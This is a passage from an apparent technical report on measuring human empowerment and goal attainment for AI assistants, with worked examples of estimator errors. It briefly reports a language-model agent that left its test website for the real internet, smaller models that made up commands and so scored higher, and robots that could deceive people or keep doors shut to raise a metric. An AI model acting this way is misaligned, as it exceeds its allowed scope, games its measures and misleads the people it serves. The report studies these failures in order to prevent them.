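This lets the agent practise skills in the states it visits, since it couldn't practise them in every possible state. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies from the same starting state without the switch, the seeking policy became unreliable.

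### What the agents did

Craftax-Classic is a fast version of Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as collecting wood and making a sword. Ji and colleagues found that after a billion steps, SEE agents consistently unlocked seven or eight achievements per episode without any reward from the game. They put the best earlier method without game rewards at about 5.5 with the same training. However, SEE also ran extra skills from copied game states, which added 0.9 simulated steps for every step in the official count.

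The agents gathered materials, made tools and avoided or killed enemies. Early in training, some built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. An agent trained only to survive didn't learn the more complex crafting, so survival alone doesn't explain these results.

In AntSoccer, a four-legged simulated robot shares an arena with a ball. The robot used its seeking policy to walk to the ball, and its skills to kick the ball in different directions. The ball started in the centre and the robot started nearby, so the kicks are stronger evidence than the walk. In BuilderBench, a robotic gripper moved behind three cubes and stayed there, then used its skills to knock the cubes in different directions.

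Ji and colleagues also reimplemented LatentGCE and Mohamed and Rezende's method and tested both on the robot tasks. Neither consistently took the robot to the ball or kept the gripper near the cubes. Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable and gave very large estimates early in training. Neither method had complete public code, so some of the difference could come from the reimplementation.

SEE's reward includes a normalising term that makes it a lower bound on influence. The term also discourages exploration, so Ji and colleagues phase it in during training. In Craftax-Classic, leaving it out altogether produced the most achievements, more than nine, but the resulting values no longer measured influence. Even with the term, SEE's estimates aren't guaranteed to be lower bounds, because the bound applies to exact expected values and SEE predicts those with networks that can overestimate.

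### Control over things that don't matter

SEE's results also depend on which variables count. An agent can score highly by making small changes to unimportant variables that it controls precisely. For example, a prisoner who can hold one arm in a thousand distinguishable positions has almost 10 bits of influence, while a free person choosing among eight cities has only 3 bits if the city is all that counts.

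In most of their tests, Ji and colleagues therefore gave the classifier only some of the available information, while the policies still received all of it. In Craftax-Classic, the classifier received 12 numbers describing the agent's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because otherwise a skill for lowering the agent's health would have counted as control over it. In AntSoccer, the classifier received the ball's two coordinates, and in BuilderBench, the positions of the cubes.

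In another run, all 42 of the ant's variables counted, including joint angles. The standard version still learned to walk to the centre of the arena, where the ant had the most room. But a variant that followed the formal definition more closely overfitted to small perturbations. Its estimate of mutual information was high, but its seeking policy barely moved. A more flexible classifier also produced higher estimates but worse behaviour than the standard one, although the estimates may not be on the same scale.

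To keep tiny differences from counting, Ji and colleagues add noise to the states when they train the classifier in the robot tasks, so a skill has to change the state by more than the noise. Large differences in something irrelevant still count.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of variables part of the definition, through a matrix called a sensor that selects the parts of the state the agent seeks to control. Someone still has to choose this matrix, and if they leave out a person's health, for example, losing control over health does not count as a loss of empowerment. Choosing the variables therefore brings back some of the judgements about what people might want that empowerment was supposed to avoid.

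### Learning from recordings alone

SEE needs an agent that can practise. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) instead estimate potential empowerment from recordings, without knowing what the recorded agents were trying to do.

The method learns a successor representation for each of 50 skills by bootstrapping, so it can evaluate skills that nobody has carried out from start to finish. It also adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures easier to tell apart, and penalizes actions unlike those in the recordings. It estimates influence as the mutual information between skill and future, which can't exceed log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits.

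In a deterministic world, the true value for such skills is close to this limit whenever their paths share no later state, even if the paths are only a millimetre apart. Garg and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the actions.

In a maze, the estimate was highest at junctions and low in dead ends. In another maze, it dropped sharply at the entrances to teleporters, where the agent couldn't control where it went next. As a simulated ant approached a ball, the estimate rose, then fell sharply when the ant kicked the ball away. The estimate also fell while a robot arm held a cube in the air, because the gripper had to stay closed to hold it.

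Garg and colleagues judged these maps by eye because the true values were unknown. They also adapted four existing estimators to recordings, but none gave a comparable map. One gave its maximum value almost everywhere, another gave virtually unlimited values, and a contrastive estimator captured only the coarse pattern.

In a further test, exploring agents received a bonus for reaching states with high estimates. This improved learning in five of nine combinations of task and dataset and didn't worsen it in the others. The bonus only has to guide agents towards useful states, so these results don't establish how accurate the estimated number of bits is.

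### Agents that act through text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures effective empowerment, so its estimates leave out unused options. Its method, EELMA, converts text into lists of numbers that are similar for different descriptions of the same situation. It then subtracts one contrastive score from another, much as ESR does.

EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the correct values on a grid puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, where the correct values could be calculated. When the descriptions were reworded, direct counting had typical errors of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 bits on the Tower of Hanoi, because it treated every wording as a new state. EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

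They also calculated the capacity of these puzzles with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. As they added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell relative to the capacity, and so did their rewards. The language models made poor use of the extra options. A gap between potential and effective empowerment can therefore come from a lack of skill as well as a lack of interest.

Song and colleagues compared four language models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward, but these figures are uncertain because there were so few models. There was no clear relationship on the fourth, a shopping site, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigation. When the WebArena results were pooled, the correlation was 0.39, compared with at most 0.16 for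 simpler measures of how varied an agent's behaviour was.

Some high scores came from control that didn't help with the task. The model Qwen did badly at tasks on a copy of Reddit but scored about as high as more successful models. In 40 per cent of its attempts, it left the test site for outside websites, including the real Reddit, which gave it many different pages to visit. In a customer-service test with very low success rates, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made up invalid commands and received a variety of error messages.

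EELMA also detected a real gain in access. In a version of the shopping site's administration pages that required a login, entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, while entering invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second score must include some estimation error.

### From an agent to a person

All these experiments measure an artificial agent's own influence. To apply the methods to people, one would first have to decide what a person can do. Like reachability under the best policy, capacity counts options that require knowledge the person doesn't have. For example, it counts opening a keypad safe as an option for someone who doesn't know the code, because they could type the right six digits. The search should cover only policies that the person could knowingly choose, which requires a model of their knowledge and abilities.

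People also can't practise for a billion steps or restart from a saved state, so the estimate would have to come from a simulator or from recordings. If nobody in the recordings has opened a door, they contain no evidence about what is behind it. If other people have opened it, we would still have to show that this person could, since they may not have the key.

A robot assistant also affects what a person's actions can achieve, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate the person's potential empowerment for a given robot policy. Suppose a robot would block the front door if its owner tried to leave at night. If the owner never tries, recordings of the house won't show that the robot would block the door. An estimator would need the robot's policy, or tests of how the robot responds.

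A person can test a few important options by trying them from time to time, for example by switching the assistant off or moving their money to another bank. Each success shows that the option was available at that moment, but a failure could mean either that the option is gone or that the person needs practice.

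## When do bits of influence and attainable goals disagree?

Even perfect estimates of empowerment and goal attainment would sometimes disagree. In the house with the unreliable app, losing the heating and losing the wall colour reduce empowerment equally, although the heating matters nine times as much for the person's goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues introduce a third quantity, goal revelation, which lies between the two kinds of measure, and use it to work out how much they can differ.

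### What an observer could learn

Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of states that follows. It is the average number of bits an observer would learn about the goal by watching the trajectory, if they started out knowing only the possible goals and how the person would pursue each one. With four equally likely goals, it can't exceed 2 bits. It is zero if the person acts the same way whatever their goal, or if their actions have no effect.

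Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

attainment floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment.

The attainment floor comes from individual power. Suppose the observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came about. If the person attains most goals, this guess is usually right, and an observer who is usually right must have learned something. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the error rate of the guesses into a minimum number of bits. For N equally likely goals, the floor is

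log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1),

or zero if e is above (N − 1)/N, the error rate of random guessing. Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e, and e = 1 − 2^I(s)/N is the highest error rate that the person's individual power I(s) allows. If four goals each have an attainment probability of 0.9 and ζ = 1, e is 0.1 and the floor is 1.37 bits. With ζ = 2, e becomes 0.19 and the floor drops to 1.00 bits, although nothing about the person's situation has changed.

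This argument requires goals that can't be achieved together, because otherwise the outcome wouldn't determine a single guess. It therefore doesn't apply to the house, where the room can be warm and the wall blue at the same time. One way to meet the requirement is to count only the first goal the person reaches, but then reaching another goal on the way to the intended one counts as a failure.

The second inequality holds because a person's goal can affect the world only through their actions. Directed information measures the contribution of those actions by counting, at each step, how much the actions so far help predict the next state beyond what the earlier states already predict. Ordinary mutual information would be too large because it also counts people's reactions to what they see. If someone picks up an umbrella whenever it rains, their actions correlate with the weather, but knowing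 those actions doesn't improve a forecast based on the weather so far. Directed information is a form of effective empowerment for a whole sequence of actions.

Directed information can exceed revelation when part of a person's behaviour does not depend on their goal. Suppose two buttons always work, the person is equally likely to want either result, and they press the wrong button 10 per cent of the time. The button determines the result, so directed information is 1 bit. But the result matches the goal only 90 per cent of the time, so revelation is 0.53 bits. The other 0.47 bits of influence come from the person's mistakes.

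The last inequality holds because empowerment here is the maximum directed information over all possible behaviours, including the person's real behaviour.

### Nine bits and no open doors

High empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can attain any goal. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person stands in a hub surrounded by four rooms and has four possible goals, each of which is to enter one of the rooms. There is also a board of seven switches that none of the goals involve. The person has three steps, and a robot decides whether the switches or the doors respond to the person.

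If the switches respond, at each step the person can flip one of the seven or none. This gives 8 choices per step and 8³ = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. If the doors respond, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hub throughout. This gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits.

| | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Attainment probability of each goal |
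|---|---|---|---|
| Switches respond | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Doors respond | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

A robot that maximises empowerment would therefore keep the doors shut. It would do so even with only two switches, which give 3 × log₂ 3, or about 4.75 bits. The gap grows without limit with the number of switches or steps. Over ten steps, the seven switches give 30 bits and the doors give 5.4. The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but this would raise revelation to 2 bits at most and wouldn't open a door.

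Counting only the person's location would reduce the switches' score to zero, but someone would have to choose the variables in advance, as with SEE. Ji and colleagues call it an open question how empowerment depends on the representation of the world.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also apply this objection to ESR, the assistant trained with contrastive scores, but this seems too strong. ESR measures effective empowerment, and a person who is trying to enter a room doesn't touch the switches. Over the three steps, their effective empowerment is 0 bits when the switches respond and 2 bits when the doors do, so working doors correctly score higher. The problem returns if the person gives up on the doors and flips switches at random, which can raise their effective empowerment to 9 bits.

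### Swapped buttons

High revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. Suppose an interface has one button for each of two equally likely goals. Each button works with probability 0.9 and otherwise visibly fails. An observer can identify the goal when the button works and learns nothing about it when the button fails, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

Now someone swaps the wiring, so that a person who wants the first goal presses its button and gets the second. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal nine times in ten, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the probability of attaining each goal falls from 0.9 to zero, and the attainment floor falls from 0.53 bits to zero. If the interface has no other buttons, directed information and empowerment are also 0.9 bits before and after the swap. Mutual information depends on whether different goals lead to different outcomes,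 but not on whether each goal leads to the right outcome.

Siddharth Reddy and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in 2022. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Reddy's group pointed out that shuffling the keys of an interface doesn't change the information from commands to results. Their solution adds a second information term to the objective and assumes that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface. Measuring attainment directly doesn't require that assumption.

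However, the fall to zero assumes that the person keeps trusting the labels. Someone who notices the swap can press the other button and get their 0.9 back. If we calculate attainment for the best possible policy, as in relative reachability, the swap makes no difference. To detect the harm, a measure needs a model of how the person actually behaves, including how quickly they would notice the swap.

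### How often do they disagree in random worlds?

These two examples were designed to make the measures disagree, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 random states, grouped into 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In each state, a person has eight actions, each with random probabilities of producing five possible outcomes. Each outcome is a goal. There is only one step, and the person always takes the action most likely to produce the outcome they want.

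The chain of inequalities held in every state, as it must if the proof and the code are correct. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation was 0.497 bits and the attainment floor was 0.274 bits. With five goals, revelation could have reached 2.32 bits. Most of the shortfall, 1.69 bits, came from actions whose outcomes overlapped, so an observer couldn't tell which action the person had taken. Another 0.14 bits was lost because two goals sometimes had the same best action.

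The next comparison ranks the 50 states in each environment by each measure. Kendall's τ is the share of state pairs that two measures order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. The attainment floor rises with individual power, so ranking the states by either gives the same order.

| Measures compared | Average τ | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
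| Revelation and attainment floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and attainment floor | 0.58 | not reported |

A τ of 0.58 means that empowerment and individual power order about 79 per cent of pairs of states the same way. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would pick the same best state only 2 per cent of the time, so the agreement that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare to a coin flip is well above chance. When the measures picked different states, the difference was often small. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation.

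They also say the test favours agreement, because it has no useless switches (every outcome is a goal) and no swaps. Adding either could completely remove the corresponding agreement. Agreement also fell as the worlds grew. The τ between empowerment and revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. Eight outcomes is still far fewer than in the environments that need approximate methods.

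### A floor from interaction logs

The attainment floor depends on how well people would do at goals they don't currently have, which logs don't record. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor from two averages that logs can provide:

- p is the share of sessions in which the person attained the goal they were pursuing.
- q is the share of all the listed goals that an average session satisfies, whether or not anyone intended it. It is the success rate one would expect by chance.

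Revelation is at least

p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates. The goals may overlap, but they must be equally likely.

Suppose a company lists ten goals people have when using its software. Users attain the goal they are pursuing in 80 per cent of sessions (p = 0.8), and an average session satisfies two of the ten goals (q = 0.2). The floor is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 bits. With 1,000 sessions, the sampling error in p moves the floor by about 0.05 bits. If p later drops to 0.5 while q stays the same, the floor falls to 0.32 bits. At p = 0.2, users do no better than chance and the floor is zero.

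If p drops further, to 0.05, the floor rises again to 0.14 bits, because missing a goal more often than chance also gives information about it, as with the swapped buttons. Anyone using this floor as a monitor therefore has to check that p is higher than q.

The calculation needs one label for which of the listed goals each session satisfied and another for which goal the person was pursuing. A program can assign the first if each goal is precisely defined, but the second is much harder to get. Guessing it from what the session achieved would repeat the mistake of hindsight relabelling, because every session that satisfied any goal would count as a success. If every session satisfied at least one goal, p would be 1 and the floor would be 2.3 bits, however badly the software worked.

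A similar error would occur if people gave up on difficult goals. Suppose users always attain five of the ten goals and attain the other five 60 per cent of the time, so p is 0.8. If they stop trying the harder five and q stays at 0.2, p rises to 1 and the reading again rises from 1.2 to 2.3 bits. Averaging success rates across goals instead of sessions would prevent this as long as every goal still has some sessions.

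The floor is useful even though p already measures attainment, because it corrects for successes the person didn't cause. The proof also works for unequal weights if q is the chance that a session satisfies a goal drawn with those weights. This helps in the example of the heating that jams on warm, if the weights are 0.8 for a warm room, 0.1 for a cold one and 0.1 for the wall colours. The jam reduces the weighted mean only from 0.90 to 0.89. But if the person leaves the temperature to chance whenever they care about the wall, q rises from 0.70 to 0.85, because the jam keeps the room warm whatever they want. The floor therefore falls from 0.17 bits to 0.01, which shows the loss of control much more clearly than the weighted mean does.

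Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend this floor for monitoring but not for training, because a system rewarded for its own reading would corrupt the measurement.

### When people make mistakes

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as high as empowerment for a fully rational person in a one-step world, if every outcome is a goal and ζ = 1. Mistakes can reverse this order, because individual power allows for them while empowerment assumes that a person can use every option perfectly. With two buttons that always work, both measures are 1 bit for a person who never presses the wrong one. If the person presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, individual power falls to log₂ 1.8 = 0.85 bits, while empowerment stays at 1 bit.

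Mistakes also limit how many options are worth offering. Suppose a robot offers a Boltzmann-rational person k options, each of which attains a different goal. The person picks the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), so their individual power is

log₂ k + ζ × log₂[e^β/(e^β + k − 1)].

This is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best k is 19.

| Options | Chance of getting the wanted one | Individual power | Empowerment |
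|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 400 | 5% | −0.12 bits | 8.64 bits |

Heitzig and Potham conclude that their robot would avoid overwhelming people with too many options. But with the best menu, this person still gets the wrong option almost half the time. The limit depends on ζ as well as on mistakes. With ζ = 1, individual power keeps rising as the menu grows, although it never exceeds 4.33 bits in this example. A higher ζ gives shorter menus and more reliable choices. At ζ = 5, the best menu has about five options, and the person gets the right one about 83 per cent of the time.

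Mistakes can also make it worthwhile for a robot to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person wants the robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If the robot obeys at once, the person gets what they want 90 per cent of the time. If it asks twice and starts again whenever the answers differ, it does the wrong thing only when both answers are wrong. The success rate rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 99 per cent.

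Each question takes time, so discounting limits how often the robot should ask. With γ = 0.99 per step, the attainment probability is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two. Asking once is therefore best, and it raises individual power from 0.67 to 0.89 bits when ζ = 2. A robot that maximises empowerment would have no reason to ask, because pressing the wrong button has as much influence as pressing the right one.

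The two measures can also disagree when people don't know what their actions do. Suppose two buttons attain different goals but have no labels. Empowerment is 1 bit, but a person who has to guess attains whichever goal they have with probability 0.5, so with ζ = 2 their individual power is −1 bit. Adding labels raises individual power to 1 bit without changing empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove a related result about a robot that maximises their measure for a single, fully rational person. The robot loses nothing by committing in advance to what it would have done anyway, and usually gains, because the person can then plan around it.

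This sensitivity to beliefs could also lead the robot to deceive people about each other's behaviour if false beliefs helped them attain more goals, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge.

### Estimating goal-based power at scale

In their August 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham leave scalable estimation of their measure to a follow-up, which doesn't appear to have been published yet. The most detailed proposal is still the two-phase learning scheme in their 2025 paper.

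The first phase trains a model of how each person would act in pursuit of each goal. The model assumes that people act partly from habit and partly by Boltzmann-rational choice, and that they expect the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. This pessimism is meant to give the robot a reason to make promises, not to be realistic. When the robot rules out harmful actions, people can pursue their goals more confidently. To learn the worst cases, the simulated robot increasingly chooses the actions that most reduce the person's chances of reaching their goal.

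The second phase keeps these models of people fixed. It simulates people pursuing randomly drawn goals and makes three updates from the recorded steps:

1. It updates the attainment probability of the current goal by bootstrapping.
2. It updates the learned sum over goals, from which individual power follows.
3. It updates the robot's estimate of long-term human power, which determines the robot's policy.

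If there are many people or goals, Heitzig and Potham suggest using single networks that take descriptions of the person and the goal as inputs. The network that estimates attainment probabilities would then be a universal value function, trained on the person's modelled behaviour instead of the best policy.

The first phase is expected to converge, but convergence is less certain in the second. The robot's policy affects what people can attain, which changes the robot's reward and therefore its policy. The forward-backward method has a similar circularity. To keep small errors from changing the policy abruptly, the robot chooses actions with probabilities that vary smoothly with their estimated values.

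Heitzig and Potham tested the scheme in a small grid, where a locked door separated one simulated person from their goal. The robot didn't know what the person wanted to reach and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. These runs stored every value in a table instead of a neural network, so they don't show whether the scheme would work in an environment too large for tables.

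## Which estimation errors change the variables that seem to matter?

In the house with the unreliable app, the heating has an importance of 0.36 and the wall colour 0.04. Suppose a learned function returns 0.52 instead of the correct 0.9 for the two temperature goals when the heating works, and is right about everything else. Someone with no control over the heating still gets the temperature they want half the time, so the heating's estimated importance is 0.9 × (0.52 − 0.5) = 0.018, less than half that of the wall colour.

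With the weighted mean, an error that is the same with and without control over a variable does not change that variable's importance. An error that halves every value halves every importance and leaves the order unchanged. Several common errors can change the order because they affect one variable's goals more than another's, or the value with control more than the value without. Except where a source is named, the worked numbers and derivations below are this report's own.

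### Noise that squaring can't cancel

Individual power with ζ = 2 adds up squared attainment probabilities, and a squared error is positive whether the estimate was too high or too low. Suppose a person can attain four goals for certain, which gives them 2 bits of power, and can't attain any of the other 10,000 goals on the list. For each of those 10,000, a network returns an estimate with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The squared errors average 0.01, so together they add about 100 to the sum, and the estimated power rises to about log₂ 104, or 6.7 bits.

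Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from axioms, one of which is that adding an unattainable goal must not change a person's power. The exact formula satisfies this axiom, but a noisy estimate of it does not. Replacing negative outputs with zero removes only about half the excess and still gives 5.8 bits.

The noise also makes losses look smaller. If the person loses two of their four goals, their true power falls by 1 bit, but the estimate falls by only log₂(104/102), or 0.03 bits. The variables still rank in the same order as long as the noise stays the same, because it adds the same 100 to every sum. But losing control of something can put a person in a situation that was rare in the network's training data, where the network's errors are larger. If the standard deviation of the errors rises from 0.1 to 0.11, the excess rises from 100 to 121. The sum then rises from 104 to 123, so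 the person's estimated power increases by 0.24 bits even though they lost half of their attainable goals.

Multiplying two independent estimates of C, instead of squaring one, removes this bias because the product of two independent errors averages zero. In the example, the sum becomes about 4 ± 1, so most estimates fall between 1.6 and 2.3 bits. The errors must be independent, but two networks trained on the same records tend to make similar mistakes. A correlation of only 0.1 leaves a tenth of the excess, which gives an estimate of 3.8 bits.

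In a simulator, one can avoid the network. Without discounting, C² is the probability that two separate attempts at the same goal both succeed, so one can estimate it by running pairs of attempts and counting how often both succeed. An unattainable goal then adds exactly zero to the estimate.

### Picking the highest estimate

The bootstrapping rule for universal value functions uses the highest estimate among the available actions, so it tends to select actions whose errors are positive. If ten actions are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high.

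Suppose the app has ten temperature buttons. When the heating works, one button produces the temperature the person wants with probability 0.9, and each of the others does so with probability 0.1. When the heating is broken, the probability is 0.5 for all ten. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best button still has the highest estimate when the heating works, and that estimate averages 0.9. When the heating is broken, the highest estimate averages 0.65. Taking the highest estimate therefore creates the most bias when all actions are equally good, which is also when the person has no control.

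A double estimator reduces the bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and reading its value from an independent set. A more pessimistic rule keeps the smaller of two estimates for each action, as *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in one of its value functions. For the ten buttons, the results are:

| Rule | Heating works | Heating dead | Importance of the heating |
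|---|---|---|---|
| Highest single estimate | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Highest after keeping the smaller of two | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Double estimator | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Keeping the smaller estimate lowers the estimated value of the best working button but still overrates the dead ones, so it barely improves the estimate of importance. The double estimator is exact here, but it can be too low when several actions are almost equally good, because it sometimes chooses a slightly worse one.

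The bias grows with the number of candidates. With a thousand equally good candidates, the highest estimate is 3.2 standard deviations too high. Some methods based on the triangle inequality take the maximum over all possible intermediate states. *Transitive RL* (2025) warns that such a maximum can exploit a positive error in any single candidate, and that learning from fixed recordings makes the problem worse. The paper tested two earlier remedies, computing the targets with an older copy of the network and using a separate network to propose intermediate states. Each had a success rate of zero on most of the paper's simulated robot tasks.

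*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* avoids favouring higher estimates in part of its training. It repeatedly halves a recorded journey until only single steps remain, then learns the values of short pieces before those of longer ones. The value of a piece is the product of the values of its two halves. These products give only the value of the recorded routes, so the method also joins different recordings to find shorter routes, and this part of the training does favour higher estimates. On the five hardest long-distance tasks in OGBench, the method raised the best average score from 55 to 64.

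### Luck counted as control

A popular shortcut replaces the maximum with an average that gives more weight to targets above the current estimate than to those below it. The simplest version uses only pairs of consecutive states and ignores the recorded actions. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) uses this version and reports that it works well in practice, but notes that it is too optimistic when outcomes are random, because it learns from lucky transitions without averaging over the possible outcomes.

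The error can completely hide a variable's influence. Suppose people in the records want a warm room as often as a cold one. The room then ends up warm in 50 per cent of cases whether the heating works (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) or is dead. Without the actions, the two sets of records look the same, so the method must return the same value for both. With a weight of 0.9 on targets above the estimate and 0.1 on those below, it returns 0.9 for "warm" in both houses. The heating's estimated importance is therefore zero for any choice of weights. Recording the actions fixes this, because the method can then average over chance outcomes for each button before comparing buttons.

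### When caution distorts the ranking

*GTRL* (2026) lists two common ways to prevent overestimation when learning from fixed recordings: making the value function conservative, or keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Both tend to underestimate the value of anything that rarely appears in the recordings.

Suppose an estimator subtracts two standard errors from each success rate, and the records contain 1,000 attempts at a temperature goal by people without control of the heating but only ten by people with it. The estimator returns 0.47 without control and 0.71 with it, a difference of 0.24 instead of 0.4. If the numbers of attempts are swapped, it returns 0.88 with control and 0.18 without, a difference of 0.70. Subtracting standard errors therefore makes a new ability look less valuable than it is and a rare loss look worse than it is. Exaggerating rare losses may be acceptable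 in a monitor, but an assistant that decides which abilities to give people would undervalue the unfamiliar ones.

### Variables left out of the features

If the features contain nothing about a variable, the estimated value is the same with and without control over it, so its estimated importance is zero. When variables are correlated in the data, the missing importance can also be wrongly attributed to another variable.

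Change the weights in the house so that the wall goals have 0.9 of the total and the temperature goals have 0.1. The true importances are then 0.36 for the wall colour and 0.04 for the heating. Suppose the features record only the temperature, and nine in ten warm rooms in the data are blue, compared with one in ten cold rooms. As the earlier section on successor features explained, the closest the features can get to "blue" is a reward of 0.9 in warm rooms and 0.1 in cold ones. Someone who wants a blue wall therefore seems to do well by turning up the heating, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Without control over the heating, they seem to get 0.5. The estimated importance of the heating is

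0.9 × (0.82 − 0.5) + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.33.

The wall colour gets zero. Someone reading these estimates would protect the heating and let the more important control go.

One can detect this before calculating any values by checking how well the features reproduce each sampled goal. The average squared error for "blue" is 0.09 in these records and would be zero if the features included the wall colour. Checking only the temperature goals would not reveal the problem.

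### Values that leak through walls

A variable can also appear to matter less when the network receives it as input but generalises badly. Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, plotted learned values in a maze. An ordinary network gave high values to places that were close to the goal in a straight line but on the other side of a wall.

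Suppose the room a person wants is two steps away through a door, but 100 steps away if someone locks it. With γ = 0.98, the attainment probability is 0.96 with the door open and 0.13 with it locked, so control of the door is worth 0.83 for this goal. If the value leaks and the network returns 0.9 for the locked door, control of the door seems worth only 0.06.

Kang and colleagues then swapped the networks and training methods to find the cause. A quasimetric network mostly stopped the leak under the training method that had produced it, while an ordinary network failed badly under quasimetric training. They conclude that the network's design prevents the leak. But the quasimetric network tended to worsen results in robot manipulation tasks. Their own design uses one network to turn states into points and another to turn goals into points, and treats the distance between the points as the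 value. Their method, which combines this design with a policy that sets its own intermediate goals, had the highest success rate on 20 of 22 OGBench datasets.

They also add a penalty for large changes in value from one recorded step to the next. This steadies training in mazes, where a single step rarely changes much. But a person can lose a lot of value in one step, such as when the last train leaves or a door locks behind them, and the penalty could hide part of that loss.

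### Records that stop after a failure

Contrastive methods can miss the variables that keep people safe. If an accident ends a recording, these methods take their examples of true future states only from before the accident, as though those states were the whole future. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this overestimates the value of goals, and that the overestimate is larger for shorter recordings.

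With γ = 0.99, a cyclist who crashes after ten steps keeps 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent, of their discounted future. Li and colleagues call this share the survival mass. Suppose a cyclist with working brakes rides for a very long time, while a cyclist without brakes crashes after ten steps. Both spend half their discounted riding time in the park, which is their goal. The correct values are 0.5 with brakes and 0.05 without, so controlling the brakes is worth 0.45 for this goal. The usual method returns 0.5 for both cyclists, so controlling the brakes appears to make no difference.

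Li and colleagues correct this in two places. They weight each training example by its survival mass, so short recordings no longer count too much. They also train a separate small network to predict the survival mass, and add the logarithm of its prediction to the score when choosing actions. The only label these corrections need is whether an episode ended in failure. In nine of twelve simulated robot tasks, the corrected method kept the robot at the goal much longer than the original did, and in the other three it kept it there at least about as long.

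When an episode reaches its time limit without a failure, the method counts the robot as having survived. Records about people are harder to label. A customer may stop appearing in a bank's logs because they switched banks or because they can no longer log in, and only the second is a loss of control.

### Ceilings and lower bounds

Some estimators have an upper limit, such as log N for InfoNCE or about 5.6 bits for the 50-skill method of Garg and colleagues. Amounts of influence above that limit look equal.

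Suppose a person has two independent controls, one with 1,024 settings and one with 64. They give 10 and 6 bits of influence, or 16 in total. Losing the larger control leaves 6 bits and losing the smaller one leaves 10, but an estimator with a ceiling of 5.6 bits gives 5.6 in all three cases, so both controls appear to have zero importance. A ceiling alone can make two losses tie but can't reverse their order. Small random errors then determine which of the tied variables ranks first.

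It helps to measure influence in parts that each fit below the ceiling. For example, a control with 1,024 settings can be split into 32 groups of 32. The first part is how much the person's action reveals about the group, and the second is how much more it reveals about the setting within that group. Each part is 5 bits, for a total of 10. For the second part, the mismatched futures must come from the same group as the true one.

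Lower bounds, such as those that Ji and colleagues get from an imperfect search for skills, cause another problem. Importance is the difference between two estimates, and the difference between two lower bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. At the junction with eight exits, suppose a training run finds four of them, which gives 2 bits. Someone then closes one exit, and a luckier run finds six of the remaining seven, which gives 2.58 bits. The person loses 0.19 bits when the exit closes, but the estimate rises by 0.58. Using the same skills before and after the change removes the difference in luck, although the estimates still miss exits that no skill uses.

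### Options that nobody has used

Suppose a house has a gas shut-off valve that nobody in the records has ever turned. The goal of being able to turn off the gas has a weight of 0.05 and can't be attained without the valve. The records are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1 of attaining this goal with the valve, so the valve's importance could be anywhere from 0 to 0.05. The wall colour's importance is 0.04, which is within that range, so we can't tell from the records which of the two matters more.

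A learned function still returns a single number, but that number depends more on the training method than on the valve. A conservative method would probably give a number close to zero, while an optimistic one might give almost anything.

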